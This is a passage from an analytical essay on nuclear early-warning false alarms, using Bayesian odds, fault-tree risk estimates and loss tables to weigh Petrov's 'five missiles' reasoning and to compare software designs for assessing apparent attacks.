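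A similar rocket could be more dangerous now if Russian procedures have changed. Podvig notes that Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies, without requiring an explosion first. He suspects that the basic procedures remain the same and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. The published condition sets no minimum number of missiles.

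## How much the size of an apparent attack proves

Russia added a size condition to its nuclear doctrine in 2024. Podvig quotes the new text, which allows nuclear use after reliable data on a "massive launch" of air and space weapons. A false alarm showing five missiles would not meet that condition, but one showing hundreds might seem to. The protection this gives depends on how well the number of missiles on a screen distinguishes real attacks from false alarms.

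The table applies the same four questions to each of the four alarms and shows whether each answer suggested a real attack or a false alarm at the time. The context column compares relations between the two countries with their relations in a quiet week.

| Alarm | Size | Pattern | Corroboration | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Real attack: about 1,400 missiles | Real attack: a recognisable first strike | False alarm: working satellites and radars detected nothing | Neither: accounts differ on how tense relations were |
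| June 1980 | Neither for six minutes, then false alarm: more ICBMs than the Soviet Union had declared launchers | False alarm: an impossible sequence | False alarm: the sensors detected nothing | Real attack, weakly: Soviet troops were in Afghanistan |
| September 1983 | False alarm: five missiles | False alarm, weakly: one launch after another, apparently from one base | False alarm, weakly: empty telescope images, but too early for radar | Real attack, weakly: very bad relations |
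| January 1995 | Neither: too few for a main attack, enough for a precursor strike | Real attack: the rocket moved like a Trident | False alarm: satellites probably detected no ICBMs | False alarm: low tension |

The size of the apparent attack clearly suggested a false alarm in 1983 and wrongly but clearly suggested a real attack in 1979. It was not a clear guide in 1980 or 1995. The lack of corroboration pointed to a false alarm in all four incidents, although the evidence for this is thin in 1983 and, in 1995, is inferred from what the satellites should have been able to detect. Forden reaches a similar count. He says that in every incident except 1983, officials decided not to respond when the satellites showed no massive attack.

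This tally overstates the value of corroboration, because all four alarms were false. A disconnected satellite would also have detected nothing each time, and so would have been right in all four cases. The weight to give a lack of detections or a small number of apparent missiles also depends on how often each would occur during a real attack.

### The odds, worked through

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two questions. It is simplest when written with odds:

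odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the attack is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alarm is false. Evidence raises the probability of a real attack if the ratio is above one, lowers it if the ratio is below one, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is exactly one.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 1,000 before the screen shows five missiles. If the probability of seeing five missiles is 0.05 in a real attack and 0.7 in a false alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or 1/14, and the odds fall to 1 to 14,000.

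Suppose the screen instead shows a structured mass raid. Half of real attacks might look like that, but only one false alarm in a hundred, so the ratio is 50 and the odds of a real attack rise to 1 to 20. The officer then checks the sensors, which are working and have detected nothing. That would be very unlikely in a real mass raid (0.0001) and is normal in a false alarm (0.99), so the ratio is 1/9,900 and the odds drop to about 1 to 198,000.

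In a crisis the odds might start at 1 to 10.

| Evidence | Starting from 1 to 1,000 | Starting from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles | 1 to 14,000 | 1 to 140 |
| Structured mass raid, sensors not yet consulted | 1 to 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Structured mass raid, working sensors silent | About 1 to 198,000 | About 1 to 1,980 |

With these numbers, a display showing a small attack divides the odds that the attack is real by 14, while sensors that detect nothing divide them by 9,900, a factor about 700 times as large. In the crisis column, a display like the one a leaked exercise scenario produces has 5 to 1 odds of showing a real attack, a probability of 83 percent, until somebody checks the sensors. That dangerous interval lasted about a minute at SAC and the Pentagon in November 1979. For anyone who learns of the attack by telephone, as Brzezinski said he did, it lasts until the next call.

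Odds as high as 5 to 1 still don't settle what to do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a model of the warnings before Pearl Harbor, includes the consequences of true, false and missed alerts in the value of a warning, so a warning about Oahu could be worth giving even though an attack there was improbable. By the same reasoning, odds of 1 to 20 are more than enough to justify starting a bomber's engines but far too low to justify launching an ICBM.

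### Where the starting odds come from

The figure of 1 to 1,000 has some basis in the American record. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, lists the conferences that NORAD called each year from 1977 to 1983 to evaluate possible threats. There were 999, and none concerned a real attack. A common rule for events that have never happened is to add one imaginary case of each kind to the count, which gives 1 real attack to 1,000 false alarms.

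But that rule mostly measures how many alarms there have been. If NORAD had called ten times as many conferences, the rule would have given 1 to 10,000 without any change in Soviet intentions. The annual number of conferences did rise, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

Professional forecasters don't agree on such odds either. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London within a month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports answers from 0.02 percent down to 0.000000005 percent, so the highest was four million times the lowest. A likelihood ratio of 1/14 can do little to bring people who disagree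 that much to the same conclusion. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says the probabilities used for sensors may also rest on so little evidence that they are fuzzy.

### If the sensors may be broken

The ratio of 1/9,900 holds only for sensors known to be working. Suppose that in a real attack there is one chance in ten that the enemy has already disabled the sensors or cut their links, and that the officer can't tell. The probability of silence in a real attack is then about 0.1, and the ratio rises to roughly 1/10. The odds that the mass raid is real are still about 1 to 198 in calm times, but in the crisis they are about 1 to 2, or one chance in three.

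A lack of detections is therefore useful evidence mainly when the equipment is known to be working. In his memorandum on the November alarm, which Odom forwarded, Brown vouched for the satellites and, just as importantly, for the systems that transmitted their data.

NORAD's crisis procedure for failed sensors made false alarms more dangerous. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of it. NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained outage, so in a nuclear crisis it would treat one as a positive sign of attack. According to Blair, it also gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts knew from other sources about the likelihood of an attack. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

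In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could supply the second positive sign the rule requires. Under Bayes' rule, intelligence can properly raise the starting odds of an attack. But the procedure, as Blair describes it, is flawed because it counts positive signs and gives no weight to a working sensor that detects nothing. In the example above, that lack of detection lowers the odds in a crisis from 5 to 1 for an attack to 1,980 to 1 against, yet the two-out-of-three rule would still treat the alarm as a high-confidence attack.

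### Counting one clue twice

Under Bayes' rule, an officer can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, or if each ratio accounts for the evidence before it. The size and pattern of an apparent attack are often not independent. In November 1979, whoever wrote the test scenario had chosen the number of missiles and their targets together. Once the officers knew that hundreds of missiles were on the screen, a sensible set of targets helped to rule out a random fault like the one of June 1980, but did almost nothing to rule out exercise data.

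Suppose an officer assigns the mass raid a ratio of 50 for its size and another 50 for its pattern, when 50 is right for the two together. The combined ratio is then 2,500, which raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 20 to 2.5 to 1 in calm times, and from 5 to 1 to 250 to 1 in a crisis. Silence from working sensors would still bring the crisis odds down to about 1 to 40. But if there is one chance in ten that an attack has disabled the sensors, the odds stay at about 25 to 1, and two modest mistakes have left the officer nearly certain of an attack that isn't happening.

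Corroboration is open to the same error. The probability of 0.0001 that satellites and radars would both detect nothing in a real attack comes from assuming that each misses a mass raid one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. If one cause, such as a failed communications line, can block warnings from both, the probability might be nearer 0.01. The crisis odds of a real attack after the sensor check would then be about 1 to 20, a hundred times higher than those calculated with 0.0001.

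### What the record leaves out

Every known alarm was false, and none led to a launch. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would therefore have been right each time. The record gives some idea of how often officers reject false alarms, but not of how often they would reject a real attack. According to Marsh, making a mistaken launch less likely makes a country more likely to fail to respond to a real attack, and vice versa.

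One Soviet incident shows how hard it is to tell good judgement from a habit of disbelief. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that automatically ordered about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, while the rest recognised the order as an error and didn't follow the standard procedure. It is reassuring that so few acted on a false order, but nobody knows how many would have obeyed a real one.

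The four cases are also unrepresentative because they are the alarms that went far enough to become famous. Of the 999 conferences that Marsh counts, at most six went on to a threat assessment conference. Some of the others may have ended quickly because one or two missiles made no sense as an attack, and others because a second sensor detected nothing, but the published totals don't give the reasons. The table above may therefore underrate both size and corroboration.

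Soviet and Russian records remain mostly closed, but Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. He notes that alarms reached the General Staff's command post fairly regularly. A more sceptical commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that the American practice of releasing documents after 25 years doesn't apply elsewhere, and that a close call can be hard to spot even in open files. American records also have gaps. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

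Some philosophers have suggested that survival itself biases the record of alarms, because nobody would be left to study one that had ended all life. Survivors will always find a record without such an alarm, however great the danger was. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this does not bias estimates drawn from history. For nuclear war, the worry is weaker in any case and matters less than secrecy, since a war in 1979 would very probably have left people able to write about it.

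### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Engineers usually estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each one. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman describes how nuclear power and spaceflight adopted this method and warns of significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence. Several analysts have applied it to false alarms and reached very different results.

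The most alarming estimate comes from *Accidental Nuclear War* by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986). They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

Results of this kind depend on whether an alarm is resolved before time runs out. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted this part of the model, give the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes as e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to resolve one. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler puts the most likely value of *y* at 3.5 minutes. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring 21 conferences on possible threats. For an apparent ICBM attack on the United States under launch on warning, the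 most likely decision time is about 20 minutes, and the chance that at least one of the 21 alarms would last longer than that is about 6 percent. For an apparent SLBM attack, the decision time is 3.25 minutes, and about eight of the 21 would last longer.

Marsh had already criticised Sennott and Crissey for treating every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assuming that retaliation is automatic if an alarm takes too long to resolve. Marsh counted only threat assessment conferences, which gave one serious false alarm a year. If the president would launch on a warning from one kind of sensor, the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. Marsh calls this a lower bound on the wait, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

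Marsh defines launch under attack as requiring both infrared and radar detection, so two separate false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. For ICBMs with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the probability is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.00005, which is one such overlap in roughly 19,500 years.

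That number is far too comforting because the calculation assumes peacetime and unrelated faults, but in November 1979 a single leak filled the displays with ICBMs and SLBMs at once. The rate of one a year is also rough, since it includes the March 1980 alarm, when the missiles were real. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) also compared response policies, including waiting for the first impact, and made the choice depend partly on how reliable the warning information is.

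Barrett and colleagues combined these pieces in a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must coincide for a disaster to happen, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. Their main assumptions were:

- False alarms arrive at random, at the American rates of 1977 to 1983, and Russia's system behaves like the American one.
- A crisis on the scale of Cuba in 1962 has a likeliest probability of 2 percent a year and lasts 13 to 30 days.
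- In a crisis, one alarm that stays unresolved can be enough to bring in the national leader.

In the main case, the estimated chance of an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm averaged 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

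The weakest input to the estimate is the probability that a leader would launch when told of an attack. No leader has done so, and the estimate counts only one who had explicitly considered it, Yeltsin in 1995. That single case gives a distribution for calm times with an average of one in three. For a crisis, the estimate has no cases and lets the probability lie anywhere between zero and one, which averages one in two. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin's briefcase was probably not active that day, the calm-time figure has no case behind it either, and the same formula would raise it to one in two. The estimate of danger would therefore rise on evidence that an incident was less dangerous than people thought.

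The paper advises readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. It also tests the model against history. The absence of such a war in the 37 years to 2012 is enough to reject an annual probability above 8 percent, but with a risk of 2 percent a year there would still be a 47 percent chance of no war in that time. A more useful finding is that the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because officers would have longer to resolve an alarm. The fault tree has no branch for the number of missiles on the screen, so the model can't show how much risk the plausibility check removes.

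Other estimates mostly cover nuclear war from any cause. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) included false alarms in one of three routes to war and put the expected probability over 66 years above 50 percent, equivalent to a constant risk of at least 1 percent a year. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 historical incidents but did not calculate a probability from them, because people disagree about how close each one came to war.

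In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 percent, according to Harvard Kennedy School, or about a quarter of a percent a year. That is less than a third of the median Barrett and colleagues estimated for false alarms alone, even though it covers every route to war. Part of the gap arises because a mistaken launch of a few missiles might kill fewer than 10 million people. The rest is probably because Barrett and colleagues' model gives a higher chance than the experts would that a leader would believe the alarm and fire.

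## Does nobody start a nuclear war with five missiles?

Petrov's remark that people don't start a war with only five missiles is a compressed argument for holding fire. It needs four premises:

1. An adversary who attacks will attack massively.
2. The display shows the whole attack.
3. False alarms tend to look small.
4. If a small attack is real, waiting costs little.

The premises about attackers, displays and false alarms are reasons to think a small alarm is false. The premise about waiting can justify holding fire even if the missiles are real, so there may still be a good reason to wait when the other premises fail to show that the alarm is false.

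### Plans for a limited attack

Petrov's instructors taught him to expect a massive American strike, but American officials had publicly discussed smaller ones for nine years. In March 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon was creating "selective and discriminating options" for responding to a limited attack. He wanted a president to have choices between doing nothing and launching a massive second strike, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) recounts. The officials who prepared the policy wanted to stop any nuclear conflict "at the lowest possible level", in the words of the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. They also wanted ways to keep a nuclear war "within clearly defined boundaries", according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited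 Nuclear Options*.

The war plans changed more slowly than the policy. Brzezinski told President Carter in March 1977 that most of the new options were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage", according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). In *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, Carter (1980) called for forces flexible enough to leave room for negotiating an end to the war. Odom, who helped draft the directive, expected a slow conflict in which leaders would spend days or weeks looking for worthwhile targets to avoid wasting scarce weapons. Reagan replaced the directive in 1981, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that every later administration accepted the direction set in 1974.

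American plans therefore allowed for a small attack when Petrov saw five launches. But American planners mostly thought of limited strikes as moves in a war that had already begun. Carter's directive assumed that fighting would probably start in Central Europe or Northeast Asia, and it called for the ability to hit armies on the move there. Five missiles launched from Montana while American and Soviet forces were not fighting would not have fit that plan. Petrov was talking only about how wars start, and his reasoning on that point was sound. A warning of five missiles would be much more credible in the middle of a conventional war.

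Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had another reason to doubt that anyone would fire very few missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*, he complained in 1974 that many of the new options were too timid and that a mild strike would probably lead the enemy to persevere or reply in kind. An attacker who agreed with him would want a decisive military effect, which might take more than five missiles, though the effect also depends on the targets.

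Even officials inside the Carter administration disagreed about whether Moscow had limited options of its own. The drafters of the 1980 directive believed it did, largely from reading Soviet military writing. Marshall Shulman thought they were giving that writing too much weight, and pointed out that a Soviet reader of American military writing could easily reach the same conclusion about Washington.

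Analysts now debate whether Russia would use a few nuclear weapons to halt a war it was losing. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that Russia has almost 1,800 warheads for non-strategic weapons, most of them shorter-range, though it apparently keeps these warheads in storage. They add that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could deepen its reliance on nuclear ones. In 2026 Lieutenant General Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency told a House committee that China and Russia had nuclear strategies "of coercion and deterrence". None of this shows that Moscow would fire first, but it is a reason not to assume that a Russian attack would be massive.

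The United States now has a missile that seems designed for a small attack. Since 2019 some of its Tridents have carried the W76-2, a warhead with a yield of about 8 kilotons, compared with 90 for the standard version. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the Navy has about 25 of these warheads. They think each submarine on patrol carries one or two missiles armed with them, each with only one or two warheads instead of the usual four or five. Such a missile adds little to a massive strike. A Russian officer who saw a single Trident today could not reason, as Petrov did, that the Americans would never plan such a small attack.

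### When five missiles is half the arsenal

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) lists 400 ICBMs for China, 350 for Russia and "10 or fewer" for North Korea. If so, five missiles would be at least half of North Korea's force. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) calls the figure surprisingly low, given how long the country has been testing them. Vann Van Diepen, an analyst at 38 North, estimates that North Korea has around 24 operational missiles and up to 48 launchers, according to the Kyiv Post's *North Korea's Growing Nuclear Arsenal Could Strain US Missile Defenses*. Five missiles would still be about a fifth of a 24-missile force.

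An American officer who sees only five missiles rise from North Korea therefore learns almost nothing from the low count about whether the attack is real, because any real attack from there would be small. The worked example assumed that only 5 percent of real attacks would show five missiles. If 90 percent of real attacks showed such small numbers, the same display would slightly raise the odds that the attack was real.

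A missile count can also understate the size of an attack, because one missile can carry several warheads. Britain keeps one missile submarine at sea, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it carries about 40 warheads. Its Trident missiles can carry up to eight each, so five fully loaded missiles could deliver every British warhead at sea. British and American submarines use identical Tridents, so a Russian officer who detected five rising from the Atlantic could not tell from the missiles alone whether the United States was attacking with a tiny part of its force or Britain with everything it had on patrol.

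### How long the count has stayed small

Even a massive attack looks small for a moment, because satellites miss roughly the first minute of each flight and some missiles rise into view before others.

The less time there is between launches, the shorter that moment is. In a 1962 letter, since published by the National Security Archive, the secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that crews at Malmstrom, the base Oko was watching in 1983, would soon be able to launch their first twenty Minutemen within thirty seconds. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Russian early-warning satellite scans its target area every three or four seconds. At the Malmstrom rate, it would detect two or three more missiles on each scan, and the count would pass five within about ten seconds. A launch from several bases would raise the count faster.

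Procedure may have brought American launches even closer together. According to the 1970s McDonnell Douglas study, Air Force rules barred any crew from launching until every crew had finished preparing. The study allowed eleven minutes for this, but Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in those years, says it took three at most.

Five missiles could be the start of an attack of any size five seconds after they appear on the screen, but a mass launch becomes much less likely if no others follow within several minutes. According to Hoffman, Petrov's panel showed a single missile for at least two minutes before the second appeared. That interval was better evidence against a massive strike than the final count, although Petrov doesn't seem to have mentioned it in his interviews. An attacker might still hold back most of its missiles, as in the precursor strike that Russian commanders may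 have feared in 1995.

A second weakness is that the display counts only missiles in areas the sensors cover. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that gaps in Russia's satellite fleet let it watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day, and that it could not detect Trident missiles launched from either ocean. They estimated that one of Russia's newer satellites could view 15 to 20 square degrees at a time, less than a tenth of the earth's face visible from that orbit. With such limited coverage, five ICBMs on the display could be the whole attack or a small part of an attack with several hundred.

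China now faces the same problem. The Pentagon believes China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and Korda report this as part of a possible Chinese move towards launching on warning. A mass launch would probably be recognisable as a mass launch by the time the warning arrives, so the delay makes the count more informative, but it also leaves less time to decide.

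### False alarms of every size

The false attack of November 1979 contained about 1,400 missiles, and in June 1980 the displays showed as many as 2,020 at a time. The size of a false alarm depends on its cause. Sunlit clouds and old rocket bodies tend to produce a few apparent missiles, test data produce however many the scenario's author chose, and a failing chip can produce almost any number.

Small false alarms are probably still much more common than large ones. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, a White House defence analyst, expected the new American infrared satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Ten years later they were setting off hundreds of routine conferences a year, though very few of the detections looked threatening.

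Large false alarms do little to weaken Petrov's argument. A small display counts against an attack as long as it is more common among false alarms than among real attacks. Suppose that 35 percent of false alarms showed five missiles, instead of the 70 percent in the worked example. Seeing five would then divide the odds of a real attack by 7 instead of 14, which is still useful evidence. The 1979 alarm does, however, refute the belief that a large display must be real.

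### What five real missiles could destroy

Firing back doesn't stop missiles already in flight, so five real missiles would land whether or not the president launched, unless defences intercepted them. The only harm that waiting adds is the loss of whatever those missiles destroy that the country would have needed for its response.

Five missiles could destroy only a small part of American nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda note that one missile with multiple warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so five could destroy at most 50 of the 400 Minutemen. Each Minuteman now carries one warhead, and submarines carry about 970 more, so the United States would lose less than 4 percent of the warheads on its ballistic missiles.

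Russia has more of its warheads in fewer places. Its forty oldest heavy missiles can carry up to 400 of the roughly 1,600 warheads on its ballistic missiles. Five Tridents with eight warheads each could, in theory, hit all forty silos. Even if all forty Trident warheads worked perfectly, Russia would have about 1,200 warheads left on its other ballistic missiles.

The best reply to the objections about limited attacks and incomplete displays is that a few missiles cannot disarm a large arsenal, so waiting can be the right response to a small attack even when it is real. If more missiles appear, the officer can reconsider. Waiting also fits the doctrine of limited war, which makes a small attack believable. Schlesinger wanted his options so that a president could answer a limited attack without starting an unlimited war, and a hasty full-scale launch would make that impossible.

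The missiles might not even be nuclear. In November 2024 Russia attacked Ukraine with its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The warheads were conventional, but a country under attack from such a missile may not know which kind it carries until it lands.

The table gives illustrative losses for each choice when the display shows five missiles. Lower numbers are better.

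| Choice | Real attack, most forces can still respond | Real attack that prevents any response | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Launch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Launch" means a full-scale launch. It is assigned a loss of 1,000 in every column because it causes a full-scale war. In December 1975 Kissinger told the National Security Council that the Minuteman force alone, launched on warning, would cause 80 million Soviet casualties. If the alarm was false, such a launch would also be an unprovoked first strike. Kennedy's advisers once told him to expect 30 million American casualties if Moscow responded to such a strike.

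As long as most forces can still respond, waiting is better whether the attack is real (100 against 1,000) or the alarm is false (0 against 1,000). The officer therefore doesn't need to know which it is or estimate the odds.

The argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles fails if so small an attack could prevent any response. A strike on the capital or on command links may need only a few weapons. The 1981 Pentagon report found that Soviet submarines could have hit American command systems before anyone could order a launch. Moscow is similarly exposed to Trident missiles fired from the Atlantic. In 1978 Pentagon analysts wrote that relying on launch under attack would require a way to pass authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" if communications with the president failed.

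In that column, waiting is worse than launching by 500 if the attack is real, but launching is worse than waiting by 1,000 if the alarm is false. Launching is therefore better only if the odds of a real attack are above 2 to 1. A government much more afraid of losing its ability to respond might replace the 1,500 with 11,000, and launching would then be better at any odds above 1 to 10. In the worked example, five missiles in a crisis gave odds of 1 to 140, so waiting would still be better. But that example assumed that real attacks are rarely small. During a war in which one side had already used a few nuclear weapons, the odds could easily exceed 1 to 10.

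The reply also fails for many countries with small arsenals. Five missiles with several warheads each could destroy most of a force of ten ICBMs, which gives the government that owns them a strong reason to launch early. An arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size. Britain has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia but avoids this problem, because a few missiles can't destroy a submarine whose position the attacker doesn't know.

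Governments can therefore make waiting safer before any alarm occurs. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure enough survived. But in 1968 SAC's planners worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. They considered launching on warning the best military response, though politically unacceptable. The McDonnell Douglas analysts later suggested making the missiles more resistant to radiation, which would address the same threat without requiring a quick launch.

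Leaders also have options that the table leaves out. In a 1981 directive, Reagan told the military not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but to be ready to send up its bombers, which it could recall. Against a handful of missiles from North Korea, the United States could also use its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. These steps can reduce the damage from a real attack, and they do much less harm than a missile launch if the alarm is false.

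An adversary who knew that officers discounted small attacks could keep an attack small enough to be discounted. American officials preferred to leave Moscow unsure how they would respond. At the 1975 meeting Brent Scowcroft, by then the national security adviser, said it was no disadvantage if the United States appeared irrational about launch on warning. Russia has been more open, since its 2024 doctrine refers publicly to a "massive launch". Russian experts had already described a massive attack as a condition for launch under attack, according to Forden and colleagues, although some Western analysts thought Russia would launch in response to a smaller one. Knowing the rule helps an attacker only if a small attack can do decisive damage, so it is less useful against a country whose forces and chain of command can survive one.

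### "Large, so believe it"

An officer who thinks that five missiles are too few to be a real attack may also come to think that a warning of 1,400 must be real. The second belief doesn't follow from the first, and it is much more dangerous because officers who wrongly believe a warning of a large attack may help to start a nuclear war. If they wrongly dismiss a small attack, a country with a large and survivable arsenal responds late.

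A large display also gives people the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose a real mass attack would destroy so many missiles in their silos that waiting would do 500 more units of harm than launching, while a mistaken launch would still do 1,000. Launching would again be better if the odds that the attack was real were above 2 to 1. In the worked example, those odds were 5 to 1 for a structured mass raid in a crisis, before anyone checked the sensors. An officer who relied on the size of the attack would therefore recommend launching in response to a display like the one in November 1979. If working sensors then detected nothing, there would no longer be a case for launching.

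Even the figure of 500 may be too high. Odom objected in 1979 that the launch-under-attack option was aimed at "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets", and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving a few minutes later in a larger strike. The 1975 RAND study concluded that saving the ICBMs did not matter enough to require launching them under attack. That judgement looks stronger now, because submarines carry about 70 percent of the warheads on American ballistic missiles, although some of those submarines are in port at any time.

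The usual argument for having the option is deterrence, which concerns what the Soviet leadership believed before deciding whether to attack. That argument gives an officer who sees 1,400 missiles on a screen no reason to think they are real.

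## Turning the plausibility check into software

A programmer has to decide in advance how many missiles would be convincing, or choose the data from which a program will work out the number, whereas an officer can doubt a display of five missiles without having set a number beforehand. Some of this judgment was already in software by 1983, when the computers at Serpukhov-15 changed their message from LAUNCH to MISSILE ATTACK as the count rose. In 1995 a Russian radar computer probably compared the Norwegian rocket with stored data on missiles.

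Detection software determines whether a signal comes from a missile and tracks the missile's path, while assessment software would determine whether the missiles amount to an attack. Detection software can be based on real examples, because every Soviet test launch could supply another infrared signature for the American system to recognise. Nobody has ever observed a nuclear missile attack, so assessment software would need a definition of one that is based on something other than real examples.

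### Four ways to write the check

The simplest design is a fixed threshold. The software compares the number of missiles on the display with a preset number and reports "attack" or "no attack". The advantage of such a rule is that anyone can read it and predict what it will do. But no threshold works for every case. A threshold of five would have reported Petrov's alarm as an attack. A threshold of six would reject a five-missile attack from North Korea, even if that was half of the country's ICBMs. A threshold high enough to reject the false raid of 1979, with its 1,400 missiles, would also have rejected a real launch from all 1,398 declared Soviet ICBM launchers.

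Adding a ceiling helps a little. A check against the number of Soviet launchers would have rejected the 2,020 ICBMs that appeared at SAC on 3 June 1980, but it would still have accepted the 200 SLBMs that appeared there more than five minutes earlier.

A plan-matcher takes in each missile's type, launch time, launch site and apparent target. It compares the whole set of missiles with a library of attack plans written by analysts, then reports the closest plan and a score. A crude score might give one point each for matching the plan's number of missiles, launch areas, timing and targets. The 1979 raid would probably have scored four. The June 1980 display might have scored one, for a believable number of SLBMs.

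The result for a small attack depends on what the analysts put in the library. Five missiles from Montana would match nothing if the library held only massive strikes, but they might match one of the limited options that Schlesinger announced in 1974 if the analysts had added those. The library still contains the officer's theory about the enemy, but as it stood at the last update. This is a practical worry, because existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", according to a Pentagon request for new software quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

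An anomaly detector asks only whether the data look familiar. It takes in the same records, measures how far they lie from a reference collection of test launches and simulated attacks, and reports "familiar" or "unfamiliar". For a single feature the calculation can be very short:

distance = |observed value − usual value| ÷ usual spread

Suppose the time between a missile's first appearance on the BMEWS radars and its impact is usually 15 minutes, with a spread of one minute. On 3 June 1980 the displays showed ICBMs as already landed about eight minutes after the first ones appeared, so the distance is (15 − 8) ÷ 1, or seven. A detector set to flag anything beyond three would have flagged this timing at once.

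Unfamiliar data can come from a broken chip, an unusual but harmless rocket or a new weapon. Russia and China are developing hypersonic weapons, some of which glide and manoeuvre on the way to the target. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders describes a new American ground system and reports that, with the older satellites, operators could see such a weapon while its motor burned and then lose it until it reappeared. A detector whose reference collection contained only ballistic missiles would flag a real attack with these weapons as unfamiliar, much as it flagged the failed chip.

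The last design is a classifier trained on thousands of simulated attacks and thousands of harmless events, each labelled as an attack or as harmless. A training algorithm adjusts the weight the program gives each feature until its output mostly agrees with the labels. Given a new display, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the attack is real. This is the most flexible of the four designs, because nobody has to write a rule or a list of plans. It is also the hardest to inspect, because the reasons for a particular output are spread over many weights.

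### The four alarms again

The table is a thought experiment, since nobody has run these programs on the original data. Its results assume a threshold of 50 and a library that contains massive strikes and a precursor strike, but no standalone limited attack. They also assume that the classifier's simulated attacks are all massive and that its harmless examples include ordinary test launches. The last two rows are invented attacks, added because all four historical alarms were false.

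| Event | Threshold of 50 | Plan-matcher | Anomaly detector | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Attack: wrong | Attack, close match: wrong | Familiar: no help | Attack, very high score: wrong |
| June 1980 | Attack after 18 seconds: wrong | No match: right | Unfamiliar | Unpredictable, high if the count dominates |
| September 1983 | No attack: right | No match: right | Unfamiliar: neither a test nor a massive strike | Low score: right |
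| January 1995 | No attack: right | Possible precursor strike: wrong | Unfamiliar: no earlier rocket from Andøya was as large | Low score, unless the Trident-like path dominates |
| Real attack with five missiles | No attack: wrong | No match: wrong | Unfamiliar | Low score: wrong |
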